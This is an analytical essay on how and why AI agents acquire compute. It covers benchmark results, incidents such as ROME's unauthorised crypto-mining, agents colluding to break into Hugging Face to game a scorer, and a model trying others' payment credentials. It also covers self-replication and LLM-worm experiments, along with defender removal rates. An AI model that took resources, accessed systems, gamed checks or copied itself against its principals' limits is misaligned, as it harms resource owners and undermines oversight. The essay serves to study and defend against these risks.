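The paper gives no separate rate for resource acquisition, but the website labels three of the jobs as concerning resources (the cloud budget, the chip cluster and the ledger). Together these produced 42 cases in 720 runs (5.8%), nearly all of them in the budget job. The rate for the other four jobs was 4.6%. The chip cluster job is the most direct test of taking compute. Agents used the wrong account in only 4 of its 240 runs (1.7%), all by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

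Even these agents were not getting compute for themselves, since the credits kept an employer's service running and the chips were for a user's training job. The agents worked in small simulated environments, mostly with one processor and 2 GB of memory, and nothing they did could have given their own models more hardware. The experiment therefore shows how often an agent takes resources that its job needs, but it cannot show how often one would do so to think faster or run more copies of itself.

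The benchmark also cannot establish why an agent took a shortcut, because the researchers' label describes only the action. The best evidence about causes is the comparison between the two permitted variants, which had the same rules and differed only in whether the shortcut was useful. Agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. In the first version of their paper, published in May 2026, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues concluded that the benchmark "reveals" that models violate instructions for instrumental reasons. In the revised version, they claim only to provide evidence for this, which is the better wording. The researchers found 11 runs in which an agent clearly mentioned that it might be in a test, and in ten of them it did not take the shortcut. Agents may also have suspected a test in other runs without writing so.

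A small follow-up suggests that modest changes can make agents much less likely to take the shortcut. The researchers ran the two Gemini models again on the three jobs with the most cases, with the official procedure blocked, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 with each of three changes: a general reminder to report obstacles, a statement of the specific rule in the prompt, and an approved way to report an obstacle as the outcome of the job. With the last change, 14 of the 18 runs ended in such a report. It is an example of what Carlsmith calls option control, because it makes staying within the rules a better option. An employer could do the same for compute by giving agents a way to ask for more and by accepting "not enough compute" as a finished job.

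Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compare their work with a study by Hopman and others, who tested whether agents covertly pursued goals in realistic scenarios, including some about resource acquisition. Hopman and others also found that agents rarely did so, but short additions to the prompt that encouraged the agent to act independently could change the rates a lot. The same model may therefore behave differently for a tenant who tells it to succeed by any means.

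### Mining during the training of ROME

The ROME case is harder to explain, because the agent's behaviour had no evident connection to its task. ROME is an open-source model for agents, which its developers describe in the technical report *Let It Flow* (2025). They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. During these attempts the agent could call tools and run code in environments that were supposed to be isolated.

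Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The alerts concerned attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations kept returning at irregular times over several training runs, so the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the developers found in their logs that the agent had started the actions behind it.

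According to the developers, the agent had mined cryptocurrency on chips assigned to training, which raised their costs and exposed them to legal risk. It had also opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone bypass the firewall. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed for the agent's tasks.

The developers call these events "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. The phrase combines two explanations with different predictions. If the mining was a side effect, it may have served no purpose. Reinforcement learning can make a useless action more common if it happens to occur in attempts that score well, and the agent could have learned the routine from text about hijacked servers.

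If the mining was an example of instrumental convergence, the agent mined because money would help it reach some goal. *Let It Flow* says that the stage of training in which agents make their attempts may last hundreds of seconds, which leaves little time to earn money and spend it. The agent would therefore need a goal that outlasted the attempt, and a later copy would need some way to reach the funds. Mining also uses up compute, so an agent that wanted more compute would have to mine first and buy chips afterwards. The developers report no purchase.

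The published description of the incident doesn't state how much the agent mined, who would have received the money, or whether the agent's reasoning connected the mining with any goal. It also gives no comparison of scores between attempts with and without mining, which would help to separate the two explanations. If the attempts with mining scored higher, training could have reinforced the habit whether or not it served a purpose. If the agent kept mining although this lowered its scores, and sent the proceeds to an account it could use later, instrumental convergence would be the more likely explanation. The published facts show that an agent can divert compute without being asked to, but not that this agent wanted compute or money.

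### The break-in at Hugging Face

Much more is known about the agents' motive in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise requires the agent to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in as an unintended byproduct of the agents' attempts to solve the exercises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' reasons. For the investigation, two staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

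Some of the exercises were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that nobody can exploit 30% to 40% of the target programs in the intended way. Agents with impossible exercises looked for a way to cheat, and within hours of finding one another on an unauthorised message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags directly. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method, a check that OpenAI had not set up.

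About 1,200 agents took part in the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that they mainly hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. Fast Company Middle East's *We finally know more about OpenAI’s rogue-agent incident* recounts that early reports described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. OpenAI's report still gives that explanation some support, stating that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions. Under either explanation, the agents wanted something that would help them pass.

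The agents did use other people's computers. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. They also used a cloud environment belonging to a customer of the provider Modal, mainly as a route to the internet. This was unauthorised resource acquisition in the sense used earlier, but the agents do not seem to have been after processing power. METR sorted the assignments that the main coordinating agent gave to others into six groups, none of which was accumulating compute. Three were ways of making a cheat look legitimate, and the rest were legitimate solutions, shared infrastructure and the attack itself. Activity against Hugging Face also fell sharply after the search had produced little about the scorer, although many of the runs had ended by then too.

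Two features of the incident are harder to explain if each agent only wanted a good score. First, some agents risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others. METR found that a general inclination to help "peers" was among the reasons agents joined the attack, and according to one researcher, their training had included cooperation with other agents in certain cases. Second, the agents maintained tools that gave the whole group internet access. Because such access is useful for many tasks, keeping it available for one another is closer to what the theory of instrumental goals predicts than taking one item and stopping.

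METR's conclusions about motive have limits. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable. Their investigation also covered events only up to 13 July, after which agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The general pattern had appeared in OpenAI's training runs two months earlier, in May. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files on the internet, which it could not reach, so it tried to break through the restriction. As in the variant of *Instrumental Choices* with the most cases, the agent could not finish its job by permitted means.

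### Anthropic's search of its records

Four incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also began with hacking exercises. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and in each incident Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found three incidents in a first search of about 141,000 records and the fourth among records that this search had missed. It then filtered about 481 million records from tests, training and internal use for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

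The four incidents in 481 million records don't show how often agents acquire compute when they can, because most of the records may come from agents that had no chance to take anything. The search looked for internet access, so it would probably miss an agent that submitted a job to a local cluster from an account other than its assigned one, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in *Instrumental Choices*. It would be more likely to find a case like ROME's, because the mining there produced traffic to the outside. Anthropic also reports only that it found nothing of similar or greater severity, so there may have been milder cases.

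One of the four incidents does involve an attempt to get money. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a harmful software package in a public repository as part of its exercise. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. To pay for the number, the model tried to use other people's credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service and continued with the exercise. Anthropic found no evidence of a goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents.

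This is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and the company has already corrected it once. In July, Anthropic accepted Claude's statements that it believed it was in a simulation. After further experiments, the company concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured carrying on, and that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its beliefs. The same caution applies to reasoning that mentions only the task. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

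### Serving a task or following a drive

An agent with a general drive to acquire compute would take spare capacity that its current task didn't need and try to keep it. Almost none of the published behaviour looks like this. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took a permitted but useless shortcut once in 210 runs. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for information about a scorer, and Mythos 5 was trying to get money for a phone number. Only ROME's mining might reflect a broader drive, but its developers published too little to tell.

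The evidence supports the claim that some agents occasionally acquire resources without permission when a task seems to require it. This fits the four premises of the previous section, in which an agent's interest in compute depends on how much it would help with the agent's goal. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that every capable agent will accumulate compute regardless of its task. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not take the shortcuts even when this meant failing the task.

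This is only partly reassuring for a provider of shared hardware. Tenants will often give agents tasks that need more compute than the tenants have rented, and agents are most likely to break the rules when they can't finish a task by permitted means. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also happened in tests where safeguards were switched off and the agents were told to hack something, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents would do the same in ordinary use.

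Short tasks also do not rule out a drive to acquire compute that appears only over longer periods. The jobs in *Instrumental Choices* ended within half an hour of working time, so the agents had little reason to save compute for later. A better test would give an agent a project lasting weeks, offer it compute that the current stage does not need, and make it possible to save the surplus for later stages. If agents took the surplus against instructions across many different projects, that would provide evidence of a general drive, which current results do not.

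## How an agent could obtain compute, and how much

An agent with a reason to expand can start with compute it can already access, as the student's agent and ROME did, but the owner can limit this by capping how much each job can use. To get more, the agent has to buy compute, persuade someone to provide it, or use other people's machines without permission.

### Buying compute

If a data-centre chip rents for $2 an hour, an agent with a small model that needs one chip would have to earn $48 a day to run continuously. An agent that uses a model like Kimi K2, which needs 16 chips, would have to earn $768 a day.

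An agent that earns more than its rent can rent compute for more copies of itself. If every copy earns 10% more than it costs, today's income pays for 10% more copies tomorrow, and their number doubles in about a week. If every copy earns 5% less than it costs, the number halves in about two weeks. Growth is unlikely to last, because copies that do the same work compete for the same customers. It stops once the average copy earns only enough to cover its rent, even if no one intervenes.

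Agents can also receive money as a gift. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes Truth Terminal, an AI with its own social media account that the researcher Andy Ayrey created as performance art. It asked for money and obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. At $2 per chip per hour, that would rent 16 chips for 65 days. Supporters then launched a cryptocurrency token associated with it, which briefly had a market value of $1 billion. But Truth Terminal was a famous novelty, so its success is weak evidence that a thousand ordinary agents could each earn enough to rent their chips.

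A know-your-customer check, in which a provider or bank verifies who its customer is, can stop an agent from buying compute even if it has the money. *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, included a simple version of this check, in which the AI model had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a forged identity card. Every model failed, often because it tried to draw the card from simple shapes. The same models were good at using compute sellers' websites, renting machines of the right size and sending cryptocurrency.

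This result may already be out of date, since UK AISI expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially as image generators improved. An agent could also avoid the forgery by finding a person to open the account. The check would then stop it only if the provider asked who was using the machines.

On some markets, an agent can pay for compute from a cryptocurrency wallet without identifying itself. Hu and Rong describe networks such as io.net and Render Network, where people rent out their own chips in exchange for tokens. An agent can also keep its keys and weights in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that the machine's owner can't read or alter. On Spore.fun, agents raise money by issuing tokens and create new agents. According to Hu and Rong, even the person who deployed one of these agents cannot shut it down alone.

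A blockchain can protect the agent's money, but the owner of the chips that run its model can still stop it. The model has to run on ordinary chips because every computer in a blockchain network checks every instruction, which would take far too much computation for a large language model. The owner can switch those chips off without seeing what is inside. To survive this, the agent needs another machine ready, with access to its keys and weights. Hu and Rong treat this kind of independence as a matter of degree, depending on how well the underlying systems resist intervention or collapse.

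Not every advertised compute market exists. The essay *Personality self-replicators* says that Moltbunker, a project advertising compute for agents, is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working version is plausible within about a year.

### Stolen accounts and borrowed models

An agent without money could use someone else's account, as human criminals already do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who profit from hijacked cloud accounts and AI services. The attacks have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent bills, and buyers on underground markets seek credentials for language models. A $200,000 bill would cover 100,000 chip-hours at the price assumed above, enough to run eleven chips for a year.

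An agent could use the same stolen credentials, although this trade is not evidence that agents steal compute on their own initiative. Claude Mythos 5 did try to use other people's payment credentials when it needed a phone number. The access lasts until the victim notices the bill or the provider notices unusual use, and one of them cancels the key. An agent with many stolen keys would keep access for longer.

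Many agents need only an account with a hosted model to run a new copy of themselves. *Personality self-replicators* points out that about 50 KB of text files define an agent built with OpenClaw, a framework for agents that pursue long-term tasks. The weights of the model Kimi K2 take up 20 million times as much space. An OpenClaw agent can instantly copy its files to a cheap machine, but the copy still depends on the company that hosts the model unless the agent copies the weights as well.

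### Tests of self-replication

Researchers were testing these abilities before agents were good at them. In an early report from the team that became METR, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems, and they built four simple agents to explore it. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), researchers at Fudan University in China claimed that two openly released models could already replicate themselves. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* gives the success rates in ten trials as 50% for a Llama model and 90% for a Qwen model. The Fudan researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them the tools to do so. The trials showed that the models could install software and fix problems that came up, but not that they could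 break into a defended machine.

*RepliBench* covers more of the process. It divides replication into obtaining the weights, getting them running on new machines, obtaining money or compute, and keeping access for a long time. It has 20 families of tests. An abstract by Black, Stickland and colleagues gives 201, but the final 1 is probably a footnote mark, since the abstract lists only 86 individual tasks.

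The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but the scoring was generous because it counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts would score above 50%. The models were weakest at getting past realistic protections on model weights and at setting up copies that kept running.

The benchmark also tests each component separately, often with simulated banks and cloud companies. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of five steps has a 33% chance of completing all five. UK AISI therefore doesn't treat success on every component as proof that a model can replicate, though it does treat failure on the components as evidence that it can't.

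Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new machines. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole process at Palisade Research, a security research group, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The agent had to get into another computer through a flaw in a web application, find credentials there, and start a working model with a copy of its own software and instructions. The researchers did not tell it what the flaw was.

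| Model running the agent | Weights it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% |

The 81% for Opus 4.6 is not strictly a self-replication rate, because Opus has no access to its own weights and installed a Qwen model instead. Any further spread would depend on that weaker model's abilities. The 33% for Qwen3.6-27B matters more here, because this model copied itself and runs on a single A100, an older data-centre chip. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, a Qwen 3.6 agent left working copies in several countries in one run, taking about 50 minutes per copy on average.

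Palisade also built a simulator that projects these results forward. In the simulation, Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Another twelve hours at that rate would bring the number to 169 million. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, but suitable chips would run out long before then. Palisade presents the simulator's result as an upper limit.

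The researchers made the task easier than it would be in reality by instructing the agents to replicate, telling them which machines to attack and giving those machines weak defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

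Cybersecurity experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* make a related objection, that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would attract attention. The objection is strongest for the largest models. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up 54 GB at 16 bits each, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about seven minutes. If the model is public, the new machine can also download it from an ordinary repository, which might not look unusual on a server that people already use for AI.

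### A worm with its own model

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without help. Traditional worms carry attacks that someone wrote in advance, so they can't infect machines where those attacks don't work. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out how to get into each machine. The model was openly available and fitted on one chip with 80 GB of memory. The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 simulated computers, including servers, workstations and smart devices.

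*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the fifteen trials, which lasted seven days each. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and installed copies of itself on 20.4. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. Only 44% of individual attempts to break in succeeded, and the rest failed mostly because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote. The worm made up for this by trying again from other machines.

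The researchers had done a lot of the work in advance. They divided the task into phases, checked that the agent had really finished one before it began the next, and wrote tools for installing new copies. In development, the model kept making errors when it tried to install copies without such tools. The results therefore show what a model can do inside a worm that experts designed. An ordinary agent that decided to spread would probably achieve less.

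Only 5 of the 33 computers represented machines with a chip able to run the model. A copy of the worm on any of the other 28 has to send requests to a machine with such a chip, so taking over those 28 adds no capacity to run the model. In the main trials, a shared pool of chips outside the simulated network ran the model for every copy, so the researchers warn that the worm may have spread faster than it could have on its own. In a separate test, the agent set up both the model and a new copy of the worm on a machine with its own chip in 22 of 32 attempts.

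The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half of them, because the model had to answer hundreds of requests for each target. Defenders would have time to respond by separating parts of the network, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and repairing the weaknesses. Repairs are essential because the worm has no central server to shut down, and surviving copies can reinfect a machine that defenders clean but don't repair.

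### Household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether models could spread on much cheaper hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the study's main experiments. The researchers connected fifteen Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and divided a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model among them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or one 500-token page every 21 minutes.

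In another experiment, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types. According to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, notes from earlier copies raised its success rate from 45% to between 61% and 84%. A group of copies could therefore improve at the task without any change to their weights.

The researchers tested spreading separately, on eight simulated Android devices that accepted connections without a password. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open model in the test completed the process without GLM-5.2's help. GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a server elsewhere and installed a much smaller Llama model on them. No model that fit on the devices managed to spread itself.

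The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's forecast that small models will close this gap by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The forecast relies on an index of general ability, so it only indirectly predicts success at this task. Speed would also remain a problem. Anthropic estimates that, on the TV boxes, the Qwen model would need 28 to 51 hours to get a new copy of a model running, and Gemma 71 to 150 hours.

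The total amount of compute would be small too. Kimwolf, a criminal network of hijacked devices, included more than two million devices at its peak. Anthropic calculates that a network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma, but their combined output would only equal that of roughly 40 H100 chips, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how much compute an agent controls. Renting 40 chips at $2 an hour each costs $1,920 a day, so the $50,000 that Truth Terminal received would pay for 26 days.

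For an agent that only needs compute, renting chips or tricking people into paying for them is much more attractive than infecting millions of TV boxes. Anthropic's researchers, quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, also consider a model that breaks into data centres quickly and one that "scams people for compute credits". The advantage of household devices is that they have no central account to close, and their owners may never notice what the devices are doing.

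### How fast copies could multiply

How much compute a spreading agent ends up with depends on how fast it makes copies and how fast others remove them. Let b be the number of new copies that each existing copy makes per day, and d the share of copies that defenders remove per day. If both stay constant, N₀ copies become

N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d) × t)

after t days. When b is larger than d, the number doubles every 0.693 ÷ (b − d) days. When d is larger, it halves every 0.693 ÷ (d − b) days. The following table shows what happens to 1,000 copies if b is 10% a day.

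| Removed per day | Trend | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Doubles every 7 days | 20,100 |
| 5% | Doubles every 14 days | 4,500 |
| 10% | Stays the same | 1,000 |
| 12% | Halves every 35 days | 550 |
| 18% | Halves every 9 days | 90 |

Defenders have to remove copies faster than the agent makes them, but they don't have to find every copy at once. A small change in how fast they remove copies can decide whether the number grows or shrinks.

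Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices from 2016, gives an idea of how quickly an agent's copies could be removed. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that 92% of infections disappeared within 14 days when internet providers quarantined the affected customers, and 74% when customers received no notice. At constant rates, that is 18% a day with quarantine and 9.6% without. If an agent added 10% more copies a day, quarantine would halve their number every nine days. Without quarantine, the number would still grow, doubling in about six months.

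Models spread over several devices are even easier to disrupt. If one of the fifteen boxes drops out, Gemma stops until another replaces it. At the slower Mirai rate of 9.6% a day for each box, a group of fifteen would lose its first box after 17 hours on average. Gemma needs at least 71 hours to get a new copy running, so it would usually fail before it could reproduce, unless it could replace lost boxes quickly. The removal rate for AI software may differ from Mirai's, but it would have to be about four times lower for the group to last an average of 71 hours before losing a box.

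Real growth would also differ from the formula. The worm's numbers rose in a roughly straight line at first, then levelled off as it ran out of easy targets. Removal may also slow, because defenders find the most visible copies first and the remaining ones are harder to find.

Differences in how well machines are guarded matter most. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 copies are on well-guarded machines, where their number shrinks by 8% a day, and 50 are on machines that nobody checks, where it grows by 5% a day. After 30 days only about 310 copies remain, and the defenders seem to be winning. After 60 days there are slightly more than 1,000 again, nearly all on the unchecked machines. Separate owners can therefore contain a spreading agent without a central authority, but only if no large group of machines goes unguarded.

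## What happens when several agents want the same machines

The case for acquiring compute has so far involved a single agent, which weighs how much extra compute would help it achieve its goal against the drawbacks of acquiring it. Rivals change this calculation because compute that one agent doesn't take may go to another.

### The defensive reason to take compute

Suppose two companies each have an agent searching for a cheaper battery design, and the first to find one wins a contract worth 100. Each agent has two chips, and its chance of winning equals its share of the chips in use, so each has a 50% chance. Then a fifth chip becomes available. Whichever agent takes it will have three of the five chips and a 60% chance. If nobody else wanted the chip, it would be worth 10 to that agent, because it would raise the agent's expected winnings from 50 to 60. But if the rival will take any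 chip the agent leaves, passing it up would lower the agent's expected winnings to 40, so the chip is worth 20 and the agent should be willing to pay twice as much for it.

An agent with modest needs can have this motive too. Suppose its own work would go no faster with another chip. Let q be the chance that a rival takes the chip if the agent doesn't, and h the harm the rival would then do to the agent's goal. Keeping the chip from the rival is worth q × h. If q is 0.5 and h is 30, the agent should give up as much as 15, in the same units as h, for a chip that it will leave idle.

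The defensive motive disappears when compute is plentiful, because a rival that finds one chip occupied can rent another. It also disappears when the agents' goals are compatible. The hospital's booking system loses nothing if the student's agent gets a faster chip, and two agents that work for the same user may each gain from the other's progress.

An agent may compete for more compute because it fears that a stronger rival will take what it already has. Good isolation addresses that fear, which removes part of the motive to compete. It does not help the battery agents, since either can win the contract without access to the other's chips.

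An agent can lose part of its share of a machine even when nobody breaks in. *Markets and Computation* (1988), by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, gives the example of a round-robin scheduler, a part of the operating system that gives every running process an equal turn on the processor. The paper points out that each process gets less time whenever another process starts new ones. If ten agents run one process each, each agent gets 10% of the processor. If one of them starts nine more, it gets 10 turns out of 19, or 53%, and the others fall to about 5% each. The others can recover their 10% by each starting nine more processes too, but then the machine has to switch among a hundred processes to do the work of ten. A provider can prevent this by dividing processor time by tenant instead of by process.

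### How much a contest wastes

Economists study such struggles with a contest model named after Tullock. In the version that *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* sets out, each player spends something to win a prize, and spending more gives a better chance of winning. In the simplest case, a player's chance is its own spending divided by everyone's spending. If the prize is worth V, and an agent spends x while the others together spend S, its expected gain is

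V × x ÷ (x + S) − x

The agent should increase its spending until one more unit adds only one unit of expected prize, which happens when V × S ÷ (x + S)² = 1. If all n agents are alike, they all spend the same amount, so S = (n − 1) × x. Putting this into the equation gives

x = (n − 1) × V ÷ n²

Together the agents spend (n − 1) × V ÷ n. The following table gives the results for a prize of 100.

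| Agents | Each spends | All spend | Average net gain for each | Gain for each if they share peacefully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

Each agent spends less as the number of rivals grows, but total spending rises. Two agents together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90% of it. If the prize is worth 100, all ten would gain from a rule that divided the machines equally and banned the spending, because each would get 10 instead of 1. But if only nine obeyed the rule, the tenth could win the whole prize by spending almost nothing. The rule therefore has to be enforced on everyone, and the agents would be better off with it as long as enforcement cost less than 90 in total. The model does not include an enforcer, but if all the machines are in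 one data centre, the owner can enforce the rule.

The amount of waste depends on how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. In the general model, each player's spending is raised to a power R before the chances of winning are calculated. With R = 2, two agents competing for a prize worth 100 spend 50 each and waste all of it. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that the size of the prize does not affect the wasted share in the classic contest, where every unit of effort costs the same. In a variant where each further unit costs more than the last, the wasted share rises with the prize, so a shortage that makes compute more valuable could also make the contest more wasteful. People in laboratory versions of the contest often spend more than the theory predicts.

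In this model, effort or money is wasted only if it produces nothing of value, like the effort of breaking into a machine or guarding it. Money that an agent pays a provider is not wasted, because the provider can use it.

### Crowded queues and idle machines

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that produced this kind of waste. The researchers asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon flooded the system with programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, more than 20,000 for each of the 117 jobs the system accepted.

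Anthropic attributes failures like this partly to how alike the agents are. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so when one chooses badly, the others often do too. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate branches of a software project the same name.

The same similarity between agents can also leave machines idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents left capacity unused even though all the information they received about the available resources was correct. Agents with the same information chose each resource with the same probabilities, and they had nothing to indicate which agent should use which resource. Suppose ten agents choose independently among ten equal machines. Even if they are equally likely to choose any machine, each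 machine has a 0.9¹⁰ (about 35%) chance of going unused, so on average about 3.5 machines are idle while agents crowd onto the others. If all ten agents choose the same machine, nine are idle. A scheduler can solve this problem by assigning one machine to each agent, without any agent having to give anything up.

The scarcity of the resource also matters. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. In each round, each model saw recent user counts as a string of digits and predicted the next count. A separate program, which knew the capacity, turned this prediction into a decision to use the resource or hold back. Groups of different models that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than a simple baseline group when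 it could serve fewer than about half the agents, but almost never overloaded it when it could serve more than about 60% of them.

Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to agents determines whether more sophisticated agents help or harm. The ratio clearly matters, but the experiment is weaker evidence about intelligence than the paper's title suggests. The baseline agents try the resource at random, with a probability Johnson sets equal to the ratio of capacity to agents, so they start with the most useful fact about the situation. When there is room for one, seven such agents overload the resource in 26% of rounds. The most sophisticated group did so in 91.5%, but it included agents designed to act against their own predictions, which would tend to try the resource when they expected it to be full.

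Some agents in that group won 84.2% of the time, but an agent in this game also wins by holding back when the resource is overloaded, and nearly all of those wins must have come that way. The win rate therefore does not show that a few agents captured the resource. Johnson also cites a separate study in which larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than small ones in the same game.

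### Selection without a motive

Competition can also fill machines with agents that expand, even if no agent wants compute. Agents that gain more compute can run more copies of themselves, and the copies inherit whatever traits led to the gain. This is selection, which works on a population and, unlike incentive, does not require any agent to have a reason to expand.

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection can act on AI agents. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated the three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes, and AI agents can meet them because developers build new versions from old ones, agents can imitate one another, and users start more copies of the agents that serve them best. Hendrycks calls such agents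 selfish because their behavior spreads them at others' expense, whether or not they intend it.

Suppose a data centre has room for 1,000 agents, of which 990 keep to one copy each and 10 belong to a type that expands. If the ratio of expanding agents to the others grows by 5% a day, the expanding type fills half the data centre after 94 days and 99% of it after 188. The calculation is the same whether the expanding agents seek compute, have users who like them and start more copies, or have a bug that stops them from closing finished processes.

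A developer can train its own agents not to want extra compute, and penalties can deter agents that respond to them, but neither stops selection if other agents keep expanding. Hendrycks expects agents under a weak rule, such as "don't get caught breaking the law", to outcompete agents that never break the law, because they have more options. Removing expanding copies quickly works against both incentive and selection, because the owner of the machines can remove a copy whatever its reason for expanding.

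The argument is weaker where its conditions are only partly met. Selection has little effect among a thousand identical copies of one agent, because there are few differences to select between. People also do much of the selecting. On rented machines, an agent spreads if someone pays for its copies, which favours agents that are useful and cheap. Hendrycks replies that selection by people also favours agents that only appear useful and agents that are hard to switch off. He accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on.

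Less capable agents sometimes outlast more capable ones. *The Energy Society* (2026) simulates agents that spend energy on thinking and working and earn it by doing jobs. When the researchers cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but the three small ones stayed active throughout. With fewer jobs, two agents also became more efficient in the cooperative version, perhaps because the best jobs were easier to find in a shorter list. A shortage of compute might therefore favour small agents that use little compute over more powerful ones.

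### Programs that fought for memory

Programs competed for computing resources long before language models existed. In Core War, a game from the 1980s, players write short programs that fight in the memory of a simulated computer. A program can copy itself, split into several processes and overwrite its opponent's code. The best ones have repaired themselves, imitated others and set traps. The standard rules give each program the same number of turns no matter how many processes it starts, so a program cannot gain more processor time by splitting, as it could under a round-robin scheduler.

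Core War's programs fight because people wrote them to. In Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray began around 1990, the competing programs evolved instead. Ray put a simple self-copying program into a virtual computer, which kept the programs off real machines, and let copying errors produce variants. Variants that copied themselves more efficiently became more common. Some lost their own copying instructions and became parasites that used a neighbour's. None of these programs had a goal or could plan, so Tierra is a clear case of selection without incentive.

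*Comparative Ecology*, a companion to *Markets and Computation*, describes another kind of parasite, which arose in a program called EURISKO. The program's rules of thumb competed for processing time. EURISKO gave more time to rules it rated as interesting, and a rule could raise its rating by creating other interesting rules. One rule reached the highest possible rating just by adding its name as a creator of rules that others had made.

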